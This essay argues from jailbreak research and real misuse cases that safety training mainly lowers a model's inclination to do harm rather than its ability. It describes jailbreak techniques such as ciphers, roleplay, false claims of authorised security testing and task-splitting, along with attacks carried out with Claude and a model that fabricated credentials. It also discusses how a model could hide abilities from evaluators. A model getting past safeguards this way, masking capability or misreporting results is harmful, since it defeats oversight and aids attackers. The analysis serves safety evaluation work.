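# Jailbreaks as evidence that safety training changes what AI models are inclined to do, not what they can do

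## The argument and the terms it needs

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Users and researchers keep finding jailbreaks, and the resulting answers are often competent, such as code that runs or chemistry that a chemist would recognise. Some people conclude that safety training changes a model's propensity, meaning how likely it is to attempt something in a given situation, but leaves its capability, meaning what it can do when it tries, roughly unchanged. If they are right, a model that pursued aims nobody had intended could use the same abilities, and a long record of refusing its users would be poor evidence that it lacked them.

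The argument starts from people misusing models, draws a conclusion about what safety training changes, and then extends it to a model with goals of its own. There is less evidence for the later steps.

### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, an optimisation procedure adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network until it can predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a huge amount of text. Predicting text about chemistry or software requires considerable knowledge of those subjects, and unless the developer filters the data, training covers their dangerous parts along with the rest. The resulting model will continue almost any text, including harmful text.

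Post-training turns this network into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of instructions and good responses, then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers use its scores to train the network further. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and it is the most visible part of safety training.

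A jailbreak works against that component. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a harmful request wrapped in a framing such as a roleplay or a hypothetical scenario. It treats the result as a failure of invariance, because the refusal disappears when the surface of the prompt changes, even though the intent stays the same. This gives some support to the larger argument, since a model that had lost the relevant knowledge should do badly on both versions.

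"Safeguards" are all the measures meant to keep users from getting harmful answers. Refusals are one of them. Developers also run classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block the harmful ones, and they monitor accounts and ban some of them. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the layering of safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring "defence-in-depth".

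A refusal is the model's own output. When a classifier blocks an answer, the model may have written it in full, but the user never sees it. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, compare this to a vase in thick bubble wrap. A person standing in front of it cannot break that vase but keeps the general ability to break vases. Similarly, a perfect filter would leave the combined system unable to do harm while the model inside kept its ability, which the filter only "masked". From outside, a refusal and a block can look identical. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological questions and found rates of silent filtering outside the model as high as 78.6%. Counting all of those missing answers as refusals would overstate how often the models themselves refused.

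### Two factors in the chance of harm

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) more carefully define both as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass, which means they concern what would happen under conditions that may never arise. A capability shows in how behaviour changes as the task gets harder, and a propensity in how it changes with the incentives: whether the prompt makes the act look justified, whether the user seems malicious, and whether anybody appears to be watching.

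One line of probability puts the two together:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

"Harm" here means that the model produces competent harmful output, regardless of what a person can then do with it. The equation holds as long as harm requires an attempt (accidents would add a second term). The first factor is the model's propensity in that situation, and the second is its capability at that level of difficulty. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the two factors.

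| Case (invented numbers) | Chance of an attempt | Chance of success given an attempt | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request to a model with refusal training | 1% | 60% | 0.6% |
| Jailbroken request to the same model | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| Jailbroken request to a model whose developer removed the capability | 70% | 2% | 1.4% |

The drop from 60% to 50% allows for a "jailbreak tax", the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak. The actual size of the tax has to be measured. The first and last rows have similar chances of harm, 0.6% and 1.4%, but the refusing model rarely attempts the task, while the model without the capability rarely succeeds at it. If something pushes the chance of an attempt to 100%, the chance of harm rises to about 60% for the refusing model and to 2% for the model without the capability. Refusal training therefore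 reduces harm only as long as the chance of an attempt stays low.

Harding and Sharadin use a deliberately thin notion of "attempting" that doesn't require a language model to have a will. A model attempts a task when being directed at that task is the best explanation of its output. Under the test they suggest, the answer should change when something that matters to the task changes, but not when the question is merely reworded. A model told to output 57 whatever happens gives the right answer to 23 plus 34 without adding, and it fails the test because it still outputs 57 when the 23 is changed to 24.

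The equation also does not imply that its two factors vary independently. *FUSE* offers rough evidence on whether they do, because it records separately how often a model complies and how severe the content is when it does. Models with comparable hazardous knowledge differed markedly in how well they held up under pressure, and the ones that held up best did not produce less usable content when they gave way. This pattern is expected if refusal training works on the first factor, but it is suggestive at most, because there were only twelve models and the correlations between the measures were weak to moderate.

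*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) offers a different sort of evidence that distinguishing capability from propensity is useful. Across six families of language models, measures of capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone. The propensities were mild, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, so the result supports the general distinction but provides little evidence about dangerous behaviour.

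### Whether reliable refusal is itself a capability

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, does not accept the distinction in this form. His *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) argues that safety and alignment are themselves capabilities. He has in mind something like the record of commercial aviation, where reliability improved by orders of magnitude over decades. In the discussion under the essay, he gave two examples of capabilities: being able to design a chemical weapon at least 50% of the time, and following, at least 99.999% of the time, an instruction never to design one.

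A commenter replied that the second example requires a propensity as well as a capability. Smart people are all capable of reliably refraining from armed robbery, yet some of them rob anyway, despite clear instructions not to. Hardly anyone would say that these robbers lacked the capability to follow the law, although one could describe them that way.

The reply seems right about the terminology, and Barak has a point about the engineering. To refuse dangerous requests reliably, a model needs the skill to recognise them in disguise. Another commenter on Barak's essay, from the opposite camp, makes the same point, arguing that developers could probably make massive progress on jailbreaks just by making models smarter, without changing their goals. The chance that a model attempts a task therefore depends on both what it recognises and what it is disposed to do about it. Some jailbreaks presumably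 succeed because the model doesn't recognise what it is helping with.

A fall in the number of successful jailbreaks need not mean that a model's dispositions have improved, since the model may only have become better at recognizing harmful requests. Better recognition also offers no protection against a model with the wrong aims, because such a model already knows that what it is doing is harmful.

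Harding and Sharadin imagine refusal training so good that no input could get the model to attempt a task it was trained to refuse. It would then be natural to say that training had removed the ability, even though it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They mention a solution from the philosophy of action, which counts only what is "practically available" to the model as an ability, but they do not insist on it. The problem doesn't arise for present models, because people do get them to try. It would matter for a model that no outsider could jailbreak, because the model's own aims might still lead it to try.

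### What a thousand refusals leave open

One competent answer shows that a model has a capability, but even a thousand refusals do not show that it lacks one, because the model may be able to answer and still be inclined to refuse.

Suppose a tester sends a model a thousand dangerous requests of one kind and the model declines them all. By the statistical rule of three, the tester can be 95% confident that the chance of the model attempting a similar request is below about 0.3%. But the tester has learned nothing about the chance that an attempt would succeed, because there were no attempts to grade, and the model could have any level of knowledge from none to expert.

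Mahran (2026) proves a more general version in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. The proof describes the model and its evaluator by which inputs each can tell apart. If the model draws every distinction the evaluator draws, and some more, it can ignore the extra ones and answer exactly as a cruder system would, and the evaluator cannot detect this from its replies. But a model cannot fake a distinction it is unable to draw, because it has to answer both inputs alike, and an evaluator that can tell them apart will notice. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not that it has no more. Anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model is cooperating.

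The theorem covers only the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for a capability but not sufficient, and it does not address whether a given model could work out the imitation. But a model can refuse without working out any imitation, since a one-sentence apology is enough to hide an ability.

A right answer can come from luck, memory or the prompt itself, so it does not always show that a model has a capability. Harding and Sharadin cite a test of causal reasoning that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had largely memorised. Luck is a poor explanation for a long, detailed procedure that works, and memory is a better one. A model that recites a dangerous document has helped the person asking but has not shown that it could solve a new problem of the same kind. "One competent answer" therefore has to mean an answer to a problem whose solution was not already in the training data or the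 prompt.

Evaluators account for this asymmetry in how they test models. They use the term "elicitation" for trying to bring out a model's full capability through prompting, tools or further training. A latent capability is one that a model has but does not ordinarily show. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose framework uses elicitation partly to "overcome model refusals", so as not to underestimate what the model can do. Some developers also test a helpful-only model, a version made without refusal training. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends testing models before adding safeguards and treating even those results as lower bounds on capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot in general rule out a given harmful capability.

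Jailbreaks are much weaker evidence about propensity than about capability, because an attacker searches for the rare situation in which the model complies. Voudouris and colleagues object that such tests sample "a tiny, adversarially selected region" of the possible contexts, so they cannot show whether a model would behave that way regularly or only under contrived provocation.

### The argument in four steps

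With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Jailbroken models give competent help with dangerous tasks.
2. So refusal training left the capability in place.
3. Refusals would not reliably stop a model that acted on aims of its own.
4. Such a model could use the capability without an attacker's prompt.

The first step is a factual claim, which experts could refute by grading the answers and finding them wrong or no better than what the attacker already had. The graders need to be experts because automated judges can overstate harm. In *FUSE*, the automated judge's harm scores were 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale than those of three domain specialists, which is enough to make a mediocre answer look alarming.

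The second step explains the first. Harding and Sharadin gave four reasons for thinking that RLHF leaves most underlying abilities alone: it changes the network little compared with pretraining, its algorithms penalise large departures from the original model's outputs, a little further training easily undoes it, and suitable prompts get round it. The first reason may be weaker now. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in AI increasingly come from post-training, although that work refines models for particular tasks and need not affect refusals. The step would fail if a helpful-only model did far better than the jailbroken version of the same model on the same dangerous tasks, or if restoring the ability took about as much training as teaching it from scratch. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how hard a capability is to elicit by the amount of computing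 that retraining takes. A modest loss of accuracy would not refute the step, since the model could still be dangerous.

The third step extends the argument from misuse to models that pursue plans of their own. Refusal training mostly rewards a model for declining users' requests, and a model carrying out its own plan has no request to decline. The training might still generalise. A model trained to refuse every question about nerve agents might also stop when its own plan called for one. Experiments could test this by giving a model an unintended aim, with nobody asking for anything harmful, and checking whether it stops at the dangerous step as reliably as it refuses harmful requests from users. It would need to stop very reliably, because an agent can keep trying. If it has a 99% chance of stopping at each opportunity, and the opportunities are independent, the chance that it goes ahead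 at least once in a hundred opportunities is about 63%.

The fourth step is easy to overlook. Besides getting past a refusal, the attacker may break the task into manageable pieces, supply missing facts, or discard nineteen bad answers and keep the twentieth. If the competence disappeared when testers removed this help, then some of it came from the attacker, and the model alone would be less capable than the jailbreak suggested.

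### A misaligned model would be able

If all four steps hold, refusal training would not have removed the dangerous abilities of a misaligned model. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The four steps do not show that any model is misaligned or likely to be, because they do not estimate how likely a model is to use those abilities when nobody asks it to. Some people regard successful jailbreaks as evidence of misalignment in themselves, but this argument does not depend on that claim.

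*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, as when it obediently helps a malicious user, and can be misaligned without necessarily being dangerous, as when it breaks rules in an effort to be helpful. Someone who thinks misaligned models are very unlikely can therefore still accept the whole argument.

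The forum post *thinking about propensity evaluations* describes two ways a developer can satisfy a regulator about a model with dangerous capabilities. The developer can show either that the model's propensity to act dangerously is below some threshold, or that the capabilities have been removed or locked away. If the four steps are right, refusals can be evidence only for the first, so a developer can't use them to prove the second.

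## Reading a misuse case as evidence of capability

The argument first claims that jailbroken models give competent help with dangerous tasks. Misuse by criminals and spies has provided a good deal of evidence on this since 2025. But headlines about hackers using AI can describe quite different events, some of which are irrelevant to the argument.

In some misuse cases, the model refuses and the attacker finds an input that gets past the refusal. In others, the attacker lies about the purpose from the start, so the request looks legitimate and the model never refuses. There are also cases where the model does a task it would do for any customer, and only the customer's purpose is criminal.

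When a model helps with a misuse it had no reason to object to, it shows a capability, but one that nobody had trained it to withhold. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean operatives who used Claude, Anthropic's model, to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, with the wages intended for the country's weapons programmes. Building the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61% of their activity, and general programming another 26%. The harm is serious, but we can learn no more about refusal training from these web pages than from an honest customer's.

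Cases involving false pretexts are harder to judge. A lie adds no skill to a model, so whatever the model does under a pretext it could already do. But developers usually leave hacking skill in on purpose, because companies pay security testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. The model is then trained to refuse to use the skill against people who haven't agreed to it. A case where someone used a pretext to get a model to hack is therefore good evidence that refusal training leaves hacking ability in place. It is much weaker evidence about nerve agents, because few honest customers need that help and a developer would lose less by removing the knowledge.

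The ideal record would show the model refusing a plain request and then complying with a disguised version of it. Real attackers seldom leave such a clear record, but testers can produce one. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes government researchers asking a model for a lethal mixture and getting an apology. After thousands of automated prompts, the same model gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe.

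A case reported as a "jailbreak" may not have involved overcoming a refusal. Willison (2026) relays an account of the "jailbreak" that led to an export control on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models. In that account, researchers gave the model code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked it to review the code for security issues. If that account is right, nobody overcame a refusal in this case.

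### Four attacks

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, in about a month. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, collected passwords and wrote malware. When the first attempts to hide the malware failed, it came up with other ways to hide it. It also read the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much ransom to demand, and the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

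The criminal used a standing instruction file to tell Claude, falsely, that the user was a security tester working under official contracts. The attack yielded real data, including patient records and a defence contractor's documents, and this is the evidence of competence. Succeeding against live systems is a stricter test than satisfying an examiner's marking scheme. But Anthropic is the only source for this account, and the sample outputs it published are simulations. The instruction file also contained detailed attack methods, so some of the skill was the criminal's own.

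In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a campaign against about 30 organisations by a group that the company identified as Chinese and state-sponsored. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms running defensive tests, and their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

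The 80 to 90% is the share of the labour that Claude did, not its success rate. Claude was good enough to get into a few important organisations, but it frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up, such as credentials that turned out not to work, so the operators had to check its results.

Splitting up the work also makes it harder to separate what Claude would ordinarily do from what it would refuse. Claude might scan a network for anyone with a plausible reason, so some of the pieces are close to ordinary use, and only the whole operation is something it would clearly refuse. The case shows that Claude could carry out the pieces. It is less clear that Claude could have coordinated the whole campaign, because the operators' software did some of the coordination.

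Of the four cases, the commercial hacking tool at first looks like the best evidence. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), written for the security company Cato Networks, follows a Russian-speaking forum user called "Trim". In March 2026 Trim published a guide to getting Claude Opus to write malware, and in June began promoting an automated tool for finding weaknesses in websites, built around Claude Opus 4.8. The guide is explicitly about overcoming refusals, and it recommends other models for when Claude still refuses.

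But the evidence of competence is poor. The claim that the product can fully assess a website in under ten minutes comes from Trim's sales pitch on a criminal forum, and Maor names no victims and cites no independent test. The product also bundles fourteen other scanning tools, one of which has more than 3,000 ready-made checks and could find many flaws without Claude.

The amateur who breached 14 companies left far better evidence. According to OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the attacker was staging further attacks from a server they had taken over. Before cleaning the machine, the server's owner copied the attacker's working directory, which included the history of the attacker's prompts, and gave it to the researchers.

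The logs summarised in Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) show that when Claude was reluctant, the attacker usually claimed to be doing authorised testing or security research. The attacker preferred vague orders such as "recon this", and Claude found the exploitable services, wrote and ran exploits for them, and extracted data and credentials. Kashif's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (2026) adds that an attempt to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency failed.

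In this case Claude was reluctant until the attacker gave a pretext, so its training clearly covered at least some of these requests. The attacker also seems to have contributed very little of the skill. The prompts were full of typos, and the attacker had asked the same agent to edit a CV with a full name on it, which is how the investigators identified them. The investigators worked from the attacker's own files, so the case does not rest on the developer's word.

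Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) adds newer cases, though it often leaves out how the attackers avoided refusals. In one, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. This is strong evidence of capability, because Claude cannot simply have memorised an attack on an undocumented flaw. It is not known whether Claude ever objected, so it is hard to say whether a refusal had been hiding the capability.

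In another case from the same publication, a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic was using Claude to write radio scripts and political briefings, then asked it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist used anonymous sources instead. Claude was clearly able to write the accusation, since it had been writing much the same kind of material for the same person.

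### How routine jailbreaks are

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) is the usual source for the claim that any model can be jailbroken. The institute, a government body, tests models before and after release. It looks for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work across a range of malicious requests, and by the time of the report it had found one for every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

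The effort required varied widely between models and between types of request. For two models released six months apart, testers needed 10 minutes to get help with biological misuse from the first, using an attack that was already public, and more than 7 hours from the second, using a new one. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team (the people who play the attacker), reported that a single model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. The institute also found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. Those answers show gaps in the refusals, and counting them as jailbreaks would exaggerate how often testers had overcome a refusal.

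Newer results are mixed. In spring 2026 the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks that took an agent several steps.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compared four leading models by the cost of breaking them. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built a toolkit that automatically recombines the components of popular jailbreaks, and ran several hundred thousand prompts covering chemical, biological, cyber and similar threats. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Breaking Grok 4.5 cost $58 across every domain, and $24 for cyber alone. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable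 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that an attacker using it would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one for either model.

"Held" means held against FAR.AI's toolkit, which deliberately leaves out some attacks. FAR.AI's headline prices also assume an attacker who makes little effort. Experts did better against GPT-5.6. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's documentation, reports that the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it fixed those particular attacks before release. These results are consistent, since a model can resist recombinations of known attacks and still be jailbroken by a specialist who invents a new one.

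So jailbreaks were still routine for specialists in mid-2026, and for some models they were within almost anyone's budget. "Routine" is the wrong word for an ordinary criminal facing the best-defended models. The misuse record fits this: for the period from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic reported no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or on Mythos, its other top model line. The attackers it caught were using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. (It can only report what it detects, of course.)

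### Why fewer jailbreaks do not mean less capability

A falling jailbreak rate does not by itself show that models are becoming less able to do harm. In its latest cyber jailbreak tests, for example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that get past the model's refusals therefore fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

Yet GPT-6 Astra is also the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cyber capability. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that a model with this rating can, given suitable tools and access, find unknown vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them across several well-protected systems, without a person directing each step. Astra is therefore the OpenAI model most capable of hacking as well as the one least inclined to do it. Of the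 two factors in the chance of harm, the chance of an attempt under a jailbreak fell while the chance of success rose.

Much of the improvement in safeguards does not involve the model's own dispositions. The UK AI Security Institute attributes recent progress partly to extra monitoring around the model and to faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Each attack a developer blocks is one fewer for users to exploit, but if a classifier does the blocking, the model itself may be unchanged.

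Greater intelligence has not made models much harder to jailbreak, although one commenter on Barak's essay predicted that it would. Davies had heard similar predictions before and has seen little sign of them coming true. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a difficult science test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097). The large gains in resistance came from companies that invested in defences.

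A single competent answer is enough to show that a model has a capability, so it hardly matters how often jailbreaks occur. As safeguards improve, though, there will be less of this evidence. If criminals cannot get anything useful out of the strongest models, there will be no misuse cases to show what those models can do, and outsiders will depend on tests that developers and government institutes run with the safeguards switched off.

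### A sample of successes

One objection is that the published cases are a biased sample, because nobody writes a report about a criminal who asked for malware, was refused and gave up. Anthropic acknowledges that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them for being notable and novel.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use, in 69% of accounts, was developing tools such as malware. Only 6.5% used the model to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network, as the espionage group did. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain some of the rise. The rating measures how worrying a case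 is rather than whether the attack worked.

Even this sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail. It leaves out attackers who escaped notice, who may well be the most competent, so the sample may be biased in both directions. These cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often misuse succeeds.

The objection is weaker against the claim about capability, because the reported successes still happened, even if they are a biased sample. It still has some force, because some of those successes may be luck. If thousands of people try to hack companies with a mediocre model, a few will have some success, and those are the ones we will read about. Attackers can also choose easy victims. The extortionist's 17 organisations came after a scan of thousands of access points, and the amateur's 14 companies are less impressive when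 we don't know how many the amateur tried. The hacktivist's record is more informative because Anthropic also gives the number of targets, and the attacker got into at least 14 of 42.

A long attack is unlikely to succeed by luck. If an attack takes ten steps and each has an even chance of working, all ten will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. An agent can improve those odds by retrying failed steps, but noticing a failure and finding another way in is a large part of hacking skill. An amateur who types "recon this" and ends up with data from one company after another probably didn't succeed by luck alone, although the companies may have been badly defended.

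## Measuring how much capability survives a jailbreak

The misuse cases show that jailbroken models can do competent work, but not how much of the models' normal ability the attackers got. Claude might have done far better for a security tester who had no need to lie to it. To find out, researchers have to compare how well a model does a task when jailbroken with how well it does the same task when nothing makes it refuse.

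If the jailbroken model does worse, refusal training may have damaged the ability, which would count against the claim that such training only changes propensity. Or the jailbreak itself may have lowered performance by burying the request in distracting or garbled text, in which case the model still has the ability.

### Answers that are no use to anyone

Early work on jailbreaks mostly counted a jailbreak as successful if the model didn't refuse, and by that standard many papers claimed success rates near 100%. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce one paper's reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into a little-used language. The original paper had shown the start of an answer that looked like bomb-making instructions. The full answers that Souly and colleagues got were mostly vacuous or incoherent, and contained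 no usable instructions for making a bomb.

An answer like that is as useless to the attacker as a refusal, but a grader that only looks for an apology will count it as a success. To see how much this matters, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers, then ran automated graders on the same answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a grader that searched for the usual phrases of refusal scored the answers 0.48 too high on average. Their own grader gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages two marks, for how specific and how convincing the answer is. It was only 0.01 too high. (Convincing is not the same as correct, though, and a confident recipe with the wrong temperature in it could still score well.)

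They also suspected that jailbreaks made models less capable. An ordinary model may answer a jailbroken prompt poorly because it is still partly unwilling, so they tested 37 jailbreaks in two experiments where willingness was not an issue. One used a model whose makers had already trained away its refusals, and the other gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions. In both, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals elsewhere tended to produce worse answers, so the jailbreaks themselves caused at least some of the loss of capability.

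### The jailbreak tax

Measuring precisely how much a jailbreak reduces a model's capability requires questions with known answers, and few people can judge whether a bomb design is good. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions. They used school mathematics and multiple-choice biology questions, which anyone can mark with an answer key, and compared the jailbroken model's score with its score before it learned to refuse.

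The researchers produced the refusals in three ways. They gave some models a standing instruction not to answer questions on the topic, and trained others further on examples of refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller Anthropic model, they relied on its existing safety training and reworded sums about apples into sums about bombs until the model refused. They also wrote a version about unicorns to check that strange subject matter alone was not confusing it. Llama 3.1 70B, an openly released Meta model with 70 billion parameters, refused 99.6% of the mathematics questions when instructed to and 95.5% after further training. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the sums about bombs.

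The measures are simple. Let $p$ be a question, $y$ its right answer, $f$ the refusing model and $f_{\text{base}}$ the baseline model. $\mathcal{A}(f,p)$ is what comes out when an attacker applies a jailbreak, and the symbol $\bot$ means that no answer came out. The success rate is the chance of getting any answer:

$$\text{JailSucc} = \Pr[\mathcal{A}(f,p) \neq \bot]$$

The utility is the chance that an answer is right, given that there is one:

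$$\text{JailUtil} = \Pr[\mathcal{A}(f,p) = y \mid \mathcal{A}(f,p) \neq \bot]$$

The jailbreak tax is the share of the baseline accuracy that has gone missing:

$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}, \qquad \text{BaseUtil} = \Pr[f_{\text{base}}(p) = y]$$

For example, Llama 3.1 70B had a baseline accuracy of 93.9% on a set of school mathematics problems. Suppose a jailbreak gets the model to answer 500 out of 1,000 such problems, and 400 of those answers are right (these numbers are invented). The success rate is 50% and the utility is 400/500, or 80%. The tax is (93.9 − 80)/93.9, or about 15%.

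The attacker ends up with 400 right answers instead of 939, a shortfall of 57%, which looks much worse than 15%. But most of the shortfall has nothing to do with accuracy. At its normal accuracy the model would have solved about 470 of the 500 problems it never answered. Only about 70 of the missing right answers come from the model doing worse on the problems it did attempt. The share of right answers that survives is

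$$\text{JailSucc} \times (1 - \text{JTax}) = 0.50 \times 0.852 \approx 0.43$$

An attacker can often improve a jailbreak's success rate by asking again, but this helps less with wrong answers, since the attacker may not be able to tell which ones are wrong.

If a jailbroken model tends to answer easy questions and refuse hard ones, leaving unanswered questions out of the jailbreak tax calculation makes the model look more accurate than it is.

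### Losses from almost nothing to 92%

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks. Two reversed the refusals, one with a counter-instruction and the other by retraining the model on ordinary questions and answers. One filled the prompt with examples of compliance, two used automated search to find a prompt that worked, one translated the question, and two had another language model keep rewriting the prompt until the target complied.

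The losses in accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The counter-instruction, the retraining and the examples of compliance reduced accuracy little or not at all. The rewriting attacks reduced it the most, and one of them removed 91% of Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics, from 94% to roughly 8%. Wrong answers could still look sound. In one case the model had correctly solved a problem about shipments of a harmless cargo, but when the cargo was drugs, it worked through the same problem in detail, misallocated some of the courier's raises, and arrived at 7 kilograms instead of 20.

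The loss was smaller for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the only model in the study whose refusals came from its developer's own safety training. The rewriting attacks got answers from it more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy was 26%.

A jailbreak's success rate was a poor guide to its tax, because some jailbreaks that got past the refusals equally often reduced accuracy by vastly different amounts. The tax did not clearly rise with problem difficulty either, and the rewriting attacks lost the largest share of accuracy on the school problems, not on competition mathematics. Nikolić and colleagues also compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that, for most attacks, the tax was about as high in the larger models.

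One success is enough to show that a model has a capability, so the jailbreak that reduces accuracy least is more informative here than the average one. Attacks that reduce accuracy a lot show only that those methods elicit the capability poorly. Several attacks recovered nearly all of the baseline accuracy, so the refusals in these experiments left the ability in place.

This is unsurprising, because a single instruction or a short round of training on refusals was unlikely to make a model forget arithmetic. A developer's safety training is much more extensive than either. The result for Claude 3.5 Haiku is more realistic, but it also concerns arithmetic, which developers have no reason to remove.

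### Stronger models lose less

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on more capable models. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from professional red-teamers and from outsiders whom the company pays for finding weaknesses. Nineteen disguise the request with a cipher, and the other nine use plainer methods such as role-play or injected instructions.

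They applied each jailbreak to harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology and science benchmarks. Since a real attacker would tune the wording, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score for each jailbreak. They did the same for the baseline. The loss is the percentage fall from the baseline score.

The table compares the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, with the strongest, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort, which lets it reason at length before answering. The jailbroken scores are averages over all 28 jailbreaks.

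| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5: normal → jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking: normal → jailbroken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio (facts related to biological weapons) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6% |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA cloning) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 25% |
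| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 6% |
| Mean relative loss | | 33.1% | | 7.7% |

The models in between mostly fit the trend. Averaging the five benchmarks in the same way gives a loss of about 24% for Sonnet 4, 19% for Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for Opus 4.5.

The 7.7% is an average of four small losses and a large one on the cloning benchmark. Without that benchmark, it would be about 3.5%. On the cloning questions, thinking at length raised Opus 4.6's normal score from 75.8% to 97.0%, but its jailbroken score was only 73.2%, so the jailbreaks erased roughly all the benefit of thinking. This result is tentative because the benchmark appears to have only 33 questions, as every normal score on it is a multiple of 1/33.

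Stronger models seem to lose less accuracy in large part because they are better at reading the disguised question. Zhu and colleagues audited transcripts from three of the models and found that success at decoding the question correlated strongly with success at answering it (r = 0.79). Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks that added more text also reduced accuracy more. The plainer jailbreaks reduced Haiku's accuracy considerably but usually caused single-digit losses in stronger models.

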